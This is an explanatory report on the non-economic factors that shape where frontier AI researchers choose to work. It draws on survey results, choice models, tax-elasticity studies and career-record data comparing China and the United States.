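# How non-economic factors steer where frontier AI researchers choose to work

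## Who frontier AI researchers are and how they choose a place

Frontier AI researchers are the scientists and engineers who help build the most capable AI models. Most of them work for frontier labs, the companies and institutes that train models at or near the best level in the world. There are few such labs, they are concentrated in a small number of cities, and they compete for the same people. A researcher with good offers in two or three countries will be rich in any of them, and so can choose based on something other than pay, such as a visa, a spouse's career, the host country's politics, or the lab's character. These choices also matter to governments, whose laws apply mainly to labs and people within their borders.

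### Who counts, and how many there are

No licence or register identifies frontier AI researchers, so studies usually count authors at top conferences as a proxy, above all at the Conference on Neural Information Processing Systems (NeurIPS). In 2025, NeurIPS accepted 5,823 papers by 25,677 authors. For the Carnegie Endowment's *Who's Ahead in the Global AI Talent Race?*, Damien Ma and Binyi Yang sampled more than 10,000 of those authors and found that about three quarters worked in China or the United States.

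Nearly everyone uses conference author lists because they are public and come out every year, but the lists match frontier researchers only loosely. Many listed authors are students or academics who have never helped train a frontier model. According to Stanford HAI's *Research and Development* (2026), a chapter of its yearly AI Index, companies made over 90 percent of the notable models of 2025, yet Peking University now heads Ma and Yang's ranking of institutions, which Google led in 2022. The lists also miss engineers who work on secret systems, because they have little to submit to a conference. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google no longer disclose the training code or the size of several of their largest systems.

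Payroll data offer another way to estimate the number of researchers. Kabir (2026), in *Anthropic’s employee bill hit $1.7 billion in one quarter*, put the cost at $107,000 per employee per month, which implies about 5,300 employees. Most of them are probably not researchers. Denain and Hutcheson (2026), in *What do frontier AI companies' job postings reveal about their plans?*, found that research made up 12 percent of openings at Anthropic and 7 percent at OpenAI in March 2026, while sales and related work made up 31 and 28 percent. If Anthropic's existing staff had the same mix as its openings, it would employ about 640 researchers. The true figure is presumably higher, because sales hiring has grown so fast recently.

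Comparing labs is harder still. In September 2025 Epoch AI (2025), a research group that tracks the industry, put OpenAI and Anthropic at thousands of full-time staff each, still well below Google DeepMind. But Epoch AI cautions in its *AI companies* database that such counts are not directly comparable, because OpenAI's total includes support staff whose counterparts at Google work outside the AI division. A fair guess from these limited figures is that there are several thousand frontier researchers worldwide, or perhaps ten or fifteen thousand on a generous definition, both well below the number of NeurIPS authors.

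Citizenship is rarely public, so analysts usually treat the country of a researcher's first degree as the country of origin. This misclassifies people who went abroad for that degree. For example, an Indian citizen with a bachelor's degree from Boston counts as American in the data but still needs an American visa.

### Where the labs are

According to Epoch AI's *Leading AI companies*, "a handful of companies and research labs" build the most powerful systems. In its estimates of computing power, Epoch AI names five leading developers: OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta Superintelligence Labs and SpaceXAI (formerly xAI). Four of the five developed in the San Francisco Bay Area. Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), the filing for its share sale, lists an address on Market Street in San Francisco, and OpenAI has its head office in the same city. The exception, Google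 DeepMind, has its head office in London and a large research staff in California.

| Place | Labs with a head office or main research site there |
|---|---|
| San Francisco Bay Area | OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta Superintelligence Labs, SpaceXAI, part of Google DeepMind |
| London | Google DeepMind |
| Beijing | Moonshot AI, Z.ai, ByteDance |
| Hangzhou | DeepSeek, Alibaba |
| Shanghai and Shenzhen | MiniMax (Shanghai), Tencent (Shenzhen) |
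| Paris | Mistral AI |

Zurich, Toronto and Singapore have strong universities and company research offices, but the leading labs are headquartered elsewhere. Stanford HAI counted 59 notable models from the United States in 2025 and 35 from China. The revenue gap is wider. Cheryl Wu and Anson Ho of Epoch AI found in October 2026 that China's six leading AI firms earn about a tenth of the combined AI revenue of OpenAI and Anthropic.

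Choosing a lab often means choosing a country. A researcher who leaves OpenAI for Anthropic can keep the same home and their children's school, while one who leaves for DeepSeek changes language, legal system and government along with the job. An outsider who sees only the move to DeepSeek cannot tell which of these changes mattered.

### What people want, what they may do, what the job offers

Some factors besides pay, such as civil rights, politics, culture and being near one's parents, are matters of taste and attachment that make life in a place better or worse at any given salary. Visas and exit rules can prevent a move entirely, as when a researcher is refused a visa for a place they very much wanted to go. Researchers may also consider the job itself, including their colleagues, the computing power available and whether they believe in the mission.

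These last attractions are professional, and only loosely non-economic. A researcher with more computing power gets more results, a better reputation and eventually more money. Very few employers can supply that computing power. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* estimates that OpenAI's capacity grew from the equivalent of 103,000 Nvidia H100 chips in 2023 to 1.7 million in 2025. With one million, a lab could do dozens of training runs on the scale of GPT-4 (OpenAI's flagship model of 2023) at the same time. Stanford HAI puts the world total at 17.1 million at the end of 2025, so OpenAI had roughly a tenth of it. By Epoch AI's figures, Anthropic spent nearly $10 billion on computing and infrastructure in the third quarter of 2026, or about six dollars for every dollar in the quarterly staff bill that Kabir reported.

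The labs with the most computing power also tend to pay the most, employ the best-known researchers and be in the same few cities. So a researcher who moves from Toronto to San Francisco "for the research" may also be moving for the money, and perhaps despite the politics. The influence of mission is a little easier to isolate, because people sometimes change labs without changing cities. Anthropic's founders, for example, left one San Francisco lab and started another there. Anthropic's founding and the fight on OpenAI's board both grew out of disagreements over safety, according to Axios' *Big-name AI founders could hit a wall* (2025).

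Preferences and constraints also overlap. A slow, uncertain visa, or one that bars a spouse from working, puts off people who would have obtained it.

### A model of the choice

Economists usually write such a choice as a sum. For one researcher and one place:

U = β·ln(pay) + V + ε

U, for utility, is how good the option looks overall. Pay enters as a logarithm, so going from $1 million to $2 million counts for as much as going from $100,000 to $200,000, and β is the weight that pay carries. V is the value of the place apart from pay. The chance term ε covers whatever an outsider cannot see, such as an old friend on the team. Each researcher takes the option with the highest U. If the chance terms follow a certain standard distribution, the type I extreme value distribution, the share of people choosing place A over place B takes what statisticians call the logit form:

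share choosing A = exp(v_A) / [exp(v_A) + exp(v_B)], where v = β·ln(pay) + V

Suppose, as an invented example, that β is 1, A pays $2 million a year, B pays $1 million, and the two places are otherwise alike. The formula reduces to 2 / (2 + 1), so 67 percent choose A. (The sums are large but not absurd. Kabir's figure for Anthropic is about $1.3 million per employee a year, though that is the company's cost, not take-home pay.) Now suppose that A's politics lower the average researcher's utility by 0.69 units. The natural logarithm of 2 is about 0.69, so the dislike cancels the double pay and the split is 50–50. If A's government then refuses visas to 20 percent of those who choose A, and they all go to B, A's share falls to 40 percent.

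| Invented case | Choose A | Work in A |
|---|---|---|
| A pays double, nothing else differs | 67% | 67% |
| A's politics also cost 0.69 | 50% | 50% |
| Same politics, and A refuses one visa in five | 50% | 40% |
| No political cost, but A refuses one visa in five | 67% | 53% |

An analyst who knows the salaries and the final 40–60 split, but not the visa refusals, will attribute the effect of those refusals to politics. The analyst would then estimate a political cost of 1.10 instead of 0.69, and conclude that A must pay three times B's salary to draw half the researchers, when double pay is enough to make half of them want to come. Economists call this premium a compensating differential, meaning the extra pay that makes someone accept a worse place or job. Overestimating it leads to the wrong remedy. If A stops refusing visas, its share rises from 40 to 50 percent without any increase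 in wages. If it keeps refusing them, it would have to offer about $3.3 million to reach 50 percent.

Because pay is measured on a logarithmic scale, it takes far more money to offset the same dislike of a government for people this well off. A dislike worth 0.69 takes an extra $100,000 to offset if the other job pays $100,000, and an extra $1 million if the other job pays $1 million.

Real cases are less clear than this one because people who expect a refusal may never apply. The constraint then looks like a preference, even in the column that records choices.

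### Stated and revealed preference

Two kinds of evidence can help separate AI researchers' preferences from the limits set by visas and employers, and each has a weakness. Stated preferences are what people say would move them. Surveys can set visa limits aside by asking about places the respondent could never get into, but answering doesn't commit anyone to moving. Revealed preferences are what people's actual moves suggest they value. Moving takes money and effort, so these moves are meaningful evidence, but they include only the moves that consulates and employers allowed. *Skilled and Mobile* (Zwetsloot, Kahn and colleagues, 2021), a survey of AI researchers about migration, describes career records as indirect evidence of the preferences that researchers "were able to act on successfully".

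The Soviet Union shows how much that qualification can matter. *Taxation and the International Mobility of Inventors* (Akcigit, Baslandze and Stantcheva, 2015) uses patent applications that record nationality to plot where Russian inventors lived abroad against each country's top tax rate. Up to 1991 the line is flat at zero because the Soviet state hardly let anyone out, so it isn't evidence that Russian inventors did not care about money. Their preferences may not have changed in 1991, but after the collapse the best of them went disproportionately to countries with low top tax rates, and they responded to taxes about as strongly as other foreign inventors did.

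### How far money moves the best inventors

The same study gives a measured benchmark for the pay term. Nobody can observe what an inventor would have earned in a country where they never worked, so the three economists looked at tax rates, which affect take-home pay and are public. They followed inventors with American patents across eight rich countries from 1977 to 2000 and ranked them by how often later patents cited their work. Then they compared the top 1 percent, the "superstars", with somewhat less cited inventors in the same country and year. Both groups had the same government and economy, but the top tax rate mainly affected the superstars.

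The result is an elasticity, the percentage change in the number of inventors when the share of income they keep rises by 1 percent. It is about 0.03 for stars living in their home country and about 1 for foreign stars. By these estimates, an average country that cut its top tax rate from 60 to 50 percent would keep 1 percent more of its own stars and attract 26 percent more foreign ones.

The logit form explains the gap between 1 and 26 without a separate assumption about patriotism. In that model the elasticity equals α(1 − P), where P is the probability that a person chooses the place and α is the weight on income after tax, the counterpart of β above. When P is close to 1, as it is for Americans in America, few people are left to persuade, and the American home elasticity is only 0.003. The elasticity is nearly α for most foreigners, whose P is close to 0. The elasticities for Britain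 and Canada, which have the busiest migration routes to the United States, fall in between, at 0.37 and 0.31. For star inventors α is about 1.2, so the β of 1 in the invented example is plausible.

The American tax reform of 1986 cut the top rate from 50 to 28 percent. The number of foreign top-1-percent inventors in the United States grew by 6.8 percent a year before the reform and by 16.4 percent a year after it. Among foreign inventors in the top 10 to 25 percent, whom the cut affected much less, annual growth fell from 12.7 to 11.3 percent.

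These figures may not hold for AI researchers, because the data end in 2000, leave out China, and cover a period when inventors seldom moved. Only 4.6 percent of the superstars changed country during their years in the sample, which average about twelve for inventors generally. Still, the study is good evidence that money matters to the most gifted people, mostly to those who have already left home or are willing to.

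Akcigit and colleagues also found that a country's tax rate influenced inventors much less if their company did a large share of its research there. Either the inventors thought their careers depended on being near the main laboratory, or the company sent them there; the patent data do not show which.

### Why researchers cluster, and when a small push matters

The pull of the main laboratory is one instance of agglomeration, the tendency of firms and skilled workers in a trade to settle near each other. In a city with five labs, a researcher who falls out with a manager can find another job without moving house, and a new lab can find staff without waiting for visas. Much of the craft of training large models is also tacit knowledge, which is hard to write down and spreads mainly through people, so researchers benefit from living near others who have it. Investors and suppliers follow, making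 the next lab easier to start. *The Global Majority in International AI Governance* (Okolo and Raji, 2026) describes a self-reinforcing cycle in which leading companies attract more talent, raise more money and strengthen their lead, to the detriment of the countries the talent leaves. The paper bases this argument on the pattern of migration, patents and models, and does not measure how strong the feedback is.

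The model can at least show why the strength of researchers' preference for being near one another matters. In the example of the invented places A and B, researchers start evenly split. A small improvement to life in A worth 0.1 units of utility, such as a tax break or a friendlier minister, raises A's share from 50 to 52.5 percent on its own. If researchers also prefer to be near one another, each ten percentage points A gains from B might make A more attractive by another 0.2 units. The first 2.5 points then bring in a further 1.25, those bring in about 0.6, and A's share settles near 55 percent, double the original gain. If the preference is twice as strong, the same improvement raises A's share to about 75 percent.

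All of this depends on the places being close to tied. Suppose instead that A starts with 95 percent of the researchers, because the labs, the chips and the colleagues are all there, and that the taste for company plays no role. The political cost of 0.69 that took A from 67 to 50 percent in the earlier example then takes it only to about 90. A loses one researcher in twenty, but B's intake almost doubles, from 5 percent to nearly 10.

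## What AI researchers say in surveys

In September and October 2019, Zwetsloot and colleagues ran the broadest survey of what would lead AI researchers to move to another country. They wrote to 3,030 people with papers at NeurIPS or the similarly regarded International Conference on Machine Learning, and 524 (17 percent) replied. At least 209 of the respondents lived in the United States, 54 in Britain and 21 in China.

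No comparable survey seems to have followed it. Newer surveys of AI researchers cover other topics, such as whether AI systems could have experiences (*Subjective Experience in AI Systems*, 2025). Most survey answers from AI researchers about moving therefore date from just before the pandemic, about three years before ChatGPT.

### What matters in a move

Respondents could tick any number of six factors that would be important to them when considering a move to another country.

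| Factor | Share who ticked it |
|---|---|
| Good professional opportunities and environment | 91% |
| Lifestyle and culture | 79% |
| Political climate of the destination | 66% |
| Friends or family in the destination | 60% |
| Ease of immigration, or incentives to come | 47% |
| Immigration difficulties where they live now | 24% |

A tick shows that a factor matters to somebody, but not how much. A researcher who would refuse any offer from a dictatorship ticks "political climate", and so does one who would slightly prefer a different governing party. The 91 and 66 percent are therefore not weights. Two thirds ticked political climate during Donald Trump's first term, yet the United States was the favourite destination by a wide margin. Most of the people who wanted to go there either didn't see American politics as much of a drawback or thought the jobs made up for it.

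*The Immigration Preferences of Top AI Researchers* (Zwetsloot, Zhang and colleagues, 2021), a longer report on the same survey, compares the answers by region. Only 41 percent of respondents living in Asia ticked political climate, against about 66 percent elsewhere, and 36 percent ticked personal relations, against about 64 percent elsewhere. Fewer than fifty respondents lived in Asia, so each Asian figure could be off by about 14 points either way, but the gaps are larger than that. Some people in China may have been wary of ticking a box about politics on a form from Western universities, but that wouldn't explain the equally wide gap for friends and family, which are not a sensitive subject. Researchers in Asia may also have fewer friends and relatives in the countries they might move to.

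Pay was not one of the six options. The closest was "good professional opportunities and environment", which the questionnaire illustrated with a job offer from an attractive organisation. Respondents drawn by a large salary or by brilliant colleagues would probably both have chosen it. An unknown part of the 91 percent therefore reflects pay, and readers cannot use the survey to rank pay against politics or family.

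### Where salary ranks

A smaller survey did include salary. Between November 2019 and January 2020, the Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), a think tank at Georgetown University, wrote to 2,325 people who had recently finished AI doctorates at twenty top American programmes and got 254 replies. In *Career Preferences of AI Talent*, Aiken, Dunham and Zwetsloot (2020) report that between 64 and 70 percent of respondents called each of four things extremely important in a job: room to grow, good colleagues, freedom to follow their own research interests, and interesting technical problems. About half said the same of salary, location and social impact. Fewer said so of family or of access to computing power and data, though that access might well rank higher today.

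American and foreign respondents differed in how they chose their first job after the doctorate. Each respondent could name up to five considerations.

| Consideration in choosing the first job | US citizens | International PhDs working in the US |
|---|---|---|
| Salary and benefits | 41% | 61% |
| Being near family and friends | 43% | 12% |
| Immigration concerns | 0% | 44% |

The citizens also named social impact more often (42 percent), and more of them called location extremely important in a future job. The two groups gave salary about the same importance when Aiken and colleagues asked what would make a future job attractive, with no limit on the number of answers, so the gap in how often they named salary doesn't necessarily mean that foreign researchers care more about money. The limit of five answers probably explains some of the difference. An American working in America can use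 one of the five on being near their parents, but most foreigners there can't get that from any local job, so they have an answer left for salary. The foreigners in this column are also people who left home and then stayed away. Akcigit and colleagues found that inventors abroad respond far more to taxes than inventors at home do, and these answers fit that pattern.

All these figures probably understate the pull of money on frontier researchers. Just over half of the CSET respondents worked in universities, although CSET's own study of career histories put the share at about a third, with 60 percent in companies. Respondents rated pay as the only unattractive feature of academic jobs, so the survey overrepresents people who had already accepted lower pay. The conference survey also overrepresents academics, with 360 respondents working only in academia and 109 only in industry. Its respondents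 had a slightly lower h-index, a measure of how much other scientists cite someone's work, than the people who didn't reply, so the researchers labs compete for hardest were a little less likely to answer.

A conjoint experiment, which Zwetsloot and colleagues proposed for later work, would be a better method. Respondents choose between pairs of invented job offers in which salary, country, visa and other features vary at random. From many such choices, the analyst estimates how much of one feature people will give up for another. This would give a compensating differential that visa refusals don't affect. Nobody seems to have run such an experiment on AI researchers.

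### Where they would go

Zwetsloot and colleagues also asked respondents which countries they thought they had a better than 25 percent chance of moving to within three years. Of those living outside the United States, 58 percent named it. Britain came next, named by 35 percent of non-residents, followed by Canada (28 percent), Switzerland (25) and France (16). Ten percent named China. In total, 78 percent of respondents either already lived in the United States or named it.

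A one-in-four chance is a low threshold, so these figures describe interest more than plans. Even among US residents, the most settled group, only 37 percent chose "none of these" when shown the list of other countries. Definite plans are much rarer. *Ten Hard Problems in Artificial Intelligence We Must Get Right* (2024) cites a 2021 survey by the US National Science Foundation in which 124 of 1,334 new American PhDs in computer and information science, or 9 percent, planned to leave the country.

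The answers imply a testable prediction. If 58 percent of the non-residents each had at least a 25 percent chance of moving to the United States, at least 14 or 15 percent of all the non-residents should have arrived by late 2022. The pandemic and an American freeze on new work visas in 2020 would make the result harder to interpret, but it would still show how well such answers predict moves.

The 10 percent who would consider moving to China were largely Chinese emigrants. About half of the respondents with a first degree from China would consider it, compared with roughly 5 percent of everyone else. Good science does not seem to be enough to change this. In a 2012 poll of 2,314 readers of the journal *Nature*, cited by Zwetsloot and colleagues, more than 60 percent expected the best work in biology and physics to be in China by 2020, but only 8 percent said they would move there. Zwetsloot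 and colleagues concluded that the United States had plenty of appeal but was held back by its visa system, while China was held back by weak appeal rather than by visas.

China's share of leading AI researchers has since grown, from 27 percent in 2022 to 41 percent in 2025, while the United States' share fell from 46 to 34 percent, according to the Carnegie count reported in The News International's *China overtakes US as top workplace for AI researchers* (2026). This doesn't necessarily contradict the survey. China trains so many AI researchers that it could overtake the United States while attracting hardly any foreigners, as long as its own graduates stay or come back. The 2019 question was about moving abroad, so it could not pick up a growing wish to stay in China.

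### Visas and families

Of respondents living in the United States, 69 percent called visa and immigration problems a serious obstacle to good AI research there. The share who said this about the country they lived in was 44 percent in Britain, 29 percent in Canada, and between 10 and 18 percent in Switzerland, China, Germany and France.

The 69 percent reflects respondents' judgement of the country, so it can include people who had no immigration difficulty themselves, such as a professor from Ohio whose best applicant could not get a visa. Far fewer respondents, 24 percent overall, said that immigration trouble where they lived would affect their own decision to move. Among those in the United States whose first degree came from another country, the figure was 40 percent. Low figures in other countries are also hard to interpret because, as Zwetsloot and colleagues point out, few people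 will complain about visas where there is little demand for foreign researchers, however bad the visa system is.

In the CSET survey behind Aiken, Dunham and Zwetsloot's *Immigration Pathways and Plans of AI Talent* (2020), 60 percent of non-citizens working in the United States reported significant difficulties with its immigration system, compared with 12 percent of non-citizens working in other countries. The 12 percent is three people out of 24, so the true figure could easily be twice as high, but the gap is too wide to be explained by the small sample. In 44 percent of the American cases, the difficulties involved a visa for a spouse or other relative. Nearly four in five of those with difficulties said the problems made them more likely to leave.

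Of the temporary residents surveyed in the United States, 74 percent planned to apply for permanent residence or citizenship. Many researchers seem to find the American immigration system miserable but put up with it because the jobs are there. Visa trouble may affect which job they take more than whether they stay. Those who depend on an employer for a visa have a reason to prefer large employers with good lawyers, and 44 percent of the foreign researchers in the United States said immigration was a main consideration in choosing their first job.

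Only 43 of the 254 respondents were working outside the United States. Aiken and colleagues asked them why they had left, first in their own words and then from a list. The importance of immigration depends heavily on which answer one takes:

- 23 percent brought it up unprompted.
- 33 percent rated the American immigration system "extremely relevant" to their decision.
- 59 percent rated it at least somewhat relevant.

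Jobs and family were the leading factors both when respondents rated a list and when they answered in their own words. On the list, 60 percent rated job opportunities abroad extremely relevant, and 57 percent, or about 25 people, said the same of family obligations, compared with 14 people for immigration. In their own words, half named family, including a partner's career, and 35 percent named research opportunities abroad. A partner's career can also be an immigration problem if the partner's visa forbids them to work.

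A more serious weakness is that the survey missed almost all the graduates who had gone to China. CSET identified nearly 3,500 graduates but found working email addresses for only about two thirds of them. Graduates working in China made up 17 percent of those it could not reach and 1 percent of those it could, so roughly nine in ten of them never received the questionnaire. The respondents who had left the United States were mostly in places like Britain, Singapore, Germany and France, and their reasons may be quite different from those of graduates who returned to China. Of the 21 respondents born in China, most of whom still worked in the United States, 71 percent saw some likelihood of returning one day.

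### How fast intentions can change

Preferences from 2019 would be a decent guide to today if they changed slowly. The best evidence on how fast they change comes from biomedicine. Azoulay, Sadun and Scur (*Before the Exodus*, 2026) were already studying the management of American biomedical labs when the second Trump administration began cancelling research grants and revoking student visas. In March 2025 they sent a short questionnaire to the labs' doctoral students and postdocs, and 916 answered, a response rate they put at 8.3 percent. They had drawn up the sample for another purpose, so they had not picked people with a grievance.

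The economists asked each question twice, once about the present and once about six months earlier. The share of respondents who were likely to stay in the United States fell from 93 to 72 percent, and the share likely to stay in academia fell from 66 to 44 percent. In a bad year, people may remember the past as better than it was. The economists could test for this bias because 262 of the respondents had told them before the end of 2024 how satisfied they were with having done a PhD, and their later memories showed no sign of it. This supports the method, although the test covered memories of satisfaction, not of plans to stay in the country.

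Foreign trainees' intentions fell further than Americans', according to Agarwal's article for the Association of American Universities, *Study Shows Early-Career Scientists in the U.S. Are Rethinking Their Future*. Europeans showed the largest drop, followed by Indians and Latin Americans. One possible reason is that Europeans have good alternatives at home. A French biologist with a decent offer in Paris was probably closer to undecided than a colleague whose home country has few labs in their field.

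There is good reason to doubt that a 21-point drop would carry over to frontier AI. Biomedical labs in the United States depend largely on federal grants, which the government was cutting, while companies build nearly all the leading AI models with their own money. But AI depends more on foreigners. Temporary visa holders make up 26 percent of doctoral students in biology and biomedicine in the United States, according to Azoulay and colleagues. The Taulbee Survey, a yearly count of computer science degrees, classed 69 percent of the country's new computer science PhDs in 2021 as non-resident. AI researchers were therefore probably less exposed than biologists to the cuts and more exposed to the visa measures. The biomedical survey can't separate the effects of the two, though visa measures can hardly explain why the Americans surveyed also became less likely to stay.

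The speed of the change is still relevant. A fifth of a population of young scientists changed their answer within half a year, before many of the announced policies had taken effect. The 2019 surveys had only one wave each, and their answers about American politics and visas could have shifted just as fast, in either direction, several times since.

### Considering leaving and leaving

The most widely quoted figure of 2025, and the least reliable, comes from a March poll by *Nature* in which 75 percent of respondents said they were considering leaving the United States because of the Trump administration's disruptions to science. *Nature* found its roughly 1,650 respondents through its own website, newsletter and social media, and one of its editors said they were not a representative sample (Rascius 2025, *75% of scientists in US weigh leaving amid Trump 'disruptions to science'*). People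 who are thinking of emigrating have more reason than others to answer a poll about it.

In the same month, 28 percent of the biomedical trainees were not confident of staying. If the same share of all American scientists were considering a move, and they were about eight times as likely as the rest to answer the poll, it would still show 75 percent. The wording must also account for some of the gap, since "considering leaving" is a weaker statement than being unlikely to stay.

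A survey that asked broader questions of a wider group found a much lower number. For *The Impact of State and Federal Policies on Academic Researchers*, Ruediger and McCracken (2026) surveyed 4,003 researchers at American academic institutions in the autumn of 2025. Eleven percent said that state and federal policies restricting research were pushing them to look for work in another state, outside academia or overseas. The share looking overseas can be no higher than that. The respondents were academics in all fields, many with tenure and children in school, so they would be less likely to move than postdocs in their twenties and thirties.

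Raffaella Sadun, one of the three economists behind the biomedical survey, acknowledges in Harvard Gazette's *Survey of young researchers raises concerns over future of science in U.S.* (2026) that people who intend to move do not always do so, although she knows several scientists who have already relocated. In a survey by the health news site STAT, 13 percent of 1,000 researchers with funding from the National Institutes of Health said their labs had lost people to other countries because of changes to that funding, according to a summary by ITIF (2026), a Washington think tank on technology policy. Because this is a share of labs rather than people, the share of staff who left is probably much smaller. If a typical lab has ten members and each affected lab lost one, about 1.3 percent of the staff went abroad.

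In the same survey, 14 percent reported that immigration policies had forced scientists, students or postdocs to turn down offers from American labs. Surveys of researchers in the United States miss these people because they never arrived. They may be the larger loss for AI, since the Carnegie Endowment (2025) judges, from limited data, that a growing share of talented Chinese AI researchers never come to America.

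## What career records show

Career records cover people the surveys missed, including graduates who never tried to leave home. Damien Ma and Binyi Yang compiled one large set for the Carnegie Endowment, which follows 10,280 researchers with papers at NeurIPS 2025, about 40 percent of all who had papers there, from their first degree to their current employer. It puts China ahead of the United States, with 41 percent of researchers to 34 percent. In 2022, the United States led by 46 percent to 27 percent.

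American visas and politics can explain only part of this reversal. About half of China's gain comes from the number of AI researchers it now educates, which has nothing to do with where anyone chose to live. The other half does reflect where people live, but it comes mainly from young researchers staying in China and much less from people leaving America.

### How firm China's lead is

Researchers entered the career histories themselves on OpenReview, the website that handles submissions to NeurIPS. *China overtakes the US in elite AI talent, Carnegie China finds* (Stan, 2026) reports that Ma and Yang processed these histories with AI coding tools and had people check the results. The earlier editions, by MacroPolo, a think tank that closed in 2025, used much smaller random samples. Chance affects the new sample less, but authors with a full career history on OpenReview may differ from those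 without one. If the United States led by just over four percentage points among the 60 percent of authors left out, the two countries would be level overall.

The Economist also drew a random sample of 600 papers from the same conference, with almost 4,000 authors, and found 37 percent of the authors in Chinese organisations and 32 percent in American ones. Co-authors usually work in the same country, so the sample is much less informative than 4,000 unrelated people would be, and the five-point lead could be partly luck. Still, Chinese organisations lead in both samples, by roughly the same margin.

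The size of the American decline is less certain. Another Carnegie study, *Have Top Chinese AI Researchers Stayed in the United States?* (Sheehan and Zhuang, 2025), puts the 2022 shares at 42 percent for the United States and 28 percent for China. By those figures, the American share has since fallen by 8 points rather than 12.

A bigger problem is that conference lists probably undercount researchers in America more than those in China. The Economist points out that Chinese scientists often need papers at top conferences to win promotion, and that Chinese companies tend to publish their models openly, while much of America's best talent works in secretive labs. The Information's *China Leads U.S. in Top AI Talent, Study Finds* puts China's share at 40.6 percent and America's at 34.2 percent, a gap of about 1,600 people across all of NeurIPS. China's lead would disappear if secrecy kept 1,600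 researchers at American labs from having a paper there. This is quite possible, since Anthropic alone may employ 640 or more researchers. Secrecy may also help explain why Google has fallen behind Peking University, Tsinghua University and South Korea's KAIST in the ranking of institutions.

Little information is available about who works inside the closed labs. The Economist looked up 483 contributors to OpenAI's GPT-5, including some in marketing and design, and found that 15 percent had a degree from a Chinese institution. By contrast, *In the AI race, Chinese talent still drives American research*, by Metz and Tan, reports that all 11 researchers whom Mark Zuckerberg named as recruits to Meta's Superintelligence Lab in June 2025 were immigrants, and that seven were born in China.

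### Where people work and when they moved

Ma and Yang also report that for each researcher with an American first degree who works in China, 30 researchers with a Chinese first degree work in the United States, down from 46 in 2022. The ratio compares where people in each group work now, regardless of when they moved. News reports have often mistaken it for a count of moves. IANS's *China struggles to lure foreign AI talent despite incentives* (2026), for example, describes one researcher making "the reverse move from the United States to China" for every 30 Chinese researchers in America.

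The difference matters because some researchers go home. A Tsinghua graduate who returns to Beijing after ten years in California reduces the 30 but does not add to the 1, because their first degree is Chinese. If everyone counted in the 30 went home, the ratio would drop to zero even if no Americans moved.

The ratio also depends on a very small number of researchers in China with American first degrees. KrASIA's *Chinese AI researchers in US torn between promise, politics* reports that 38 percent of top AI researchers at American organisations in 2022 had graduated from Chinese universities. Ma and Yang report a rise of 4 points since then, to about 42 percent, or some 1,500 people in their sample. At 30 to 1, that implies about 50 people with American first degrees working in China. Some of them are presumably Chinese citizens who went to college in America and then returned. The same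 group was probably a handful in the smaller 2022 sample, so the ratio's fall from 46 to 30 may be chance.

Ma and Yang report a "net gain" of 2,145 researchers for the United States and a net loss of 1,729 for China. Within rounding, each figure is the number of authors who work in the country minus the number who earned their first degree there. Like the ratio, these totals built up over decades, and they don't show which way people moved in 2025.

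Retention rates, the share of researchers from a country who now work there, are easier to interpret. Ma and Yang put them at 89 percent for the United States, 77 percent for South Korea, 69 percent for China and 60 percent for Europe. South Korea has a higher rate than China although none of the leading frontier labs is Korean, so researchers evidently have reasons to stay home besides a job at such a lab.

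A country can also keep its own researchers without attracting many from elsewhere. About 3 percent of authors working in China took their first degrees abroad, compared with about two thirds in the United States. The US figure comes from multiplying the American share of first degrees (13 percent) by the American retention rate. This gives 12 percent of all authors, or about a third of those working in the United States, and the rest came from abroad.

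### Why China's share rose

A simple sum separates the number of researchers China produces from the proportion it keeps:

share working in China = (share originating in China × retention rate) + foreigners working in China

The figures for 2019 below come from Sheehan and Zhuang, and those for 2022 and 2025 from Ma and Yang.

| | 2019 | 2022 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Authors with a first degree from China | 29% | 46% | 57% |
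| Share of those who work in China | 37% | 57% | 69% |
| Chinese-origin authors working in China, as a share of all authors | 11% | 26% | 39% |
| Everyone working in China, as a share of all authors | 11% | 27% | 41% |

Between 2022 and 2025, the share of all authors who both originated and worked in China rose by 13 points, from 26 to 39 percent. Two changes contributed: the share originating in China grew by 11 points, and retention, the percentage of that group working in China, grew by 12. With the other factor held at its average for the two years, origin accounts for about 7 points of the rise (0.11 × 0.63) and retention for about 6 (0.12 × 0.515). Using averages is a convention, and other choices put the contribution of origin anywhere between 6.3 and 7.6 points. The split is almost the same if the period starts in 2019, with origin accounting for about 15 points of a rise of nearly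 29 and retention for about 14.

Foreigners account for almost none of it. Before rounding, the last two rows of the table differed by about 0.9 points in 2022 and 1.3 in 2025, and an increase that small could itself come from rounding. Yet China has tried hard to recruit foreigners. The Straits Times' *In race with US, China struggles to recruit foreign AI researchers* (2026) describes a new visa for scientists and lucrative research grants. Exceptions include Omar Yaghi, a Nobel laureate in chemistry who left the United States in 2026 to lead an AI-driven research centre at Tsinghua.

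Education explains most of the growth in Chinese-origin authors. China awarded about 1.7 million bachelor's degrees in science and engineering in 2020, against 500,000 in the United States, a ratio of 3.4 to 1, according to 凤凰网's *美媒：全球近六成顶尖AI人才本科出自中国，41%最终留在中国工作* (2026), a Chinese news site's report on an article that Ma wrote for the Washington Post. NeurIPS authors with first degrees from China outnumber those with first degrees from the United States by a little over 4 to 1, so the number of science graduates accounts for most of the gap. Some of the rest may be because Chinese authors are keener to submit papers to win promotion.

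The fall in the United States' share of authors doesn't mean that researchers left the country. NeurIPS accepted 2,671 papers in 2022, according to MacroPolo's *The Global AI Talent Tracker 2.0* (2023), and more than twice as many in 2025. If the number of authors grew at the same rate as the number of papers, the number working in the United States rose by about 60 percent, while the number working in China more than tripled.

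Ma and Yang take the growing share of Chinese-origin researchers among those working in America as a sign that the country "remains a magnet". That share is a poor measure of attraction when Chinese-origin researchers are becoming a larger part of every group. A better measure is the share of authors with Chinese first degrees who work in America, which fell from 38 percent in 2022 to about 25 percent in 2025. In 2025, 42 percent of US-based authors came from China. They made up about 14 percent of all authors, while everyone with a Chinese first degree made up 57 percent.

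| Where authors with a Chinese first degree work | 2019 | 2022 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| China | 37% | 57% | 69% |
| United States | 56% | about 38% | about 25% |
| Other countries | 7% | about 5% | about 6% |

The share of Chinese graduates in AI research who work in the United States fell by more than half in six years, from over 50% to about a quarter. The United States still attracts far more of them than any other foreign country, and the number working there has probably grown.

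### Those already in America mostly stayed

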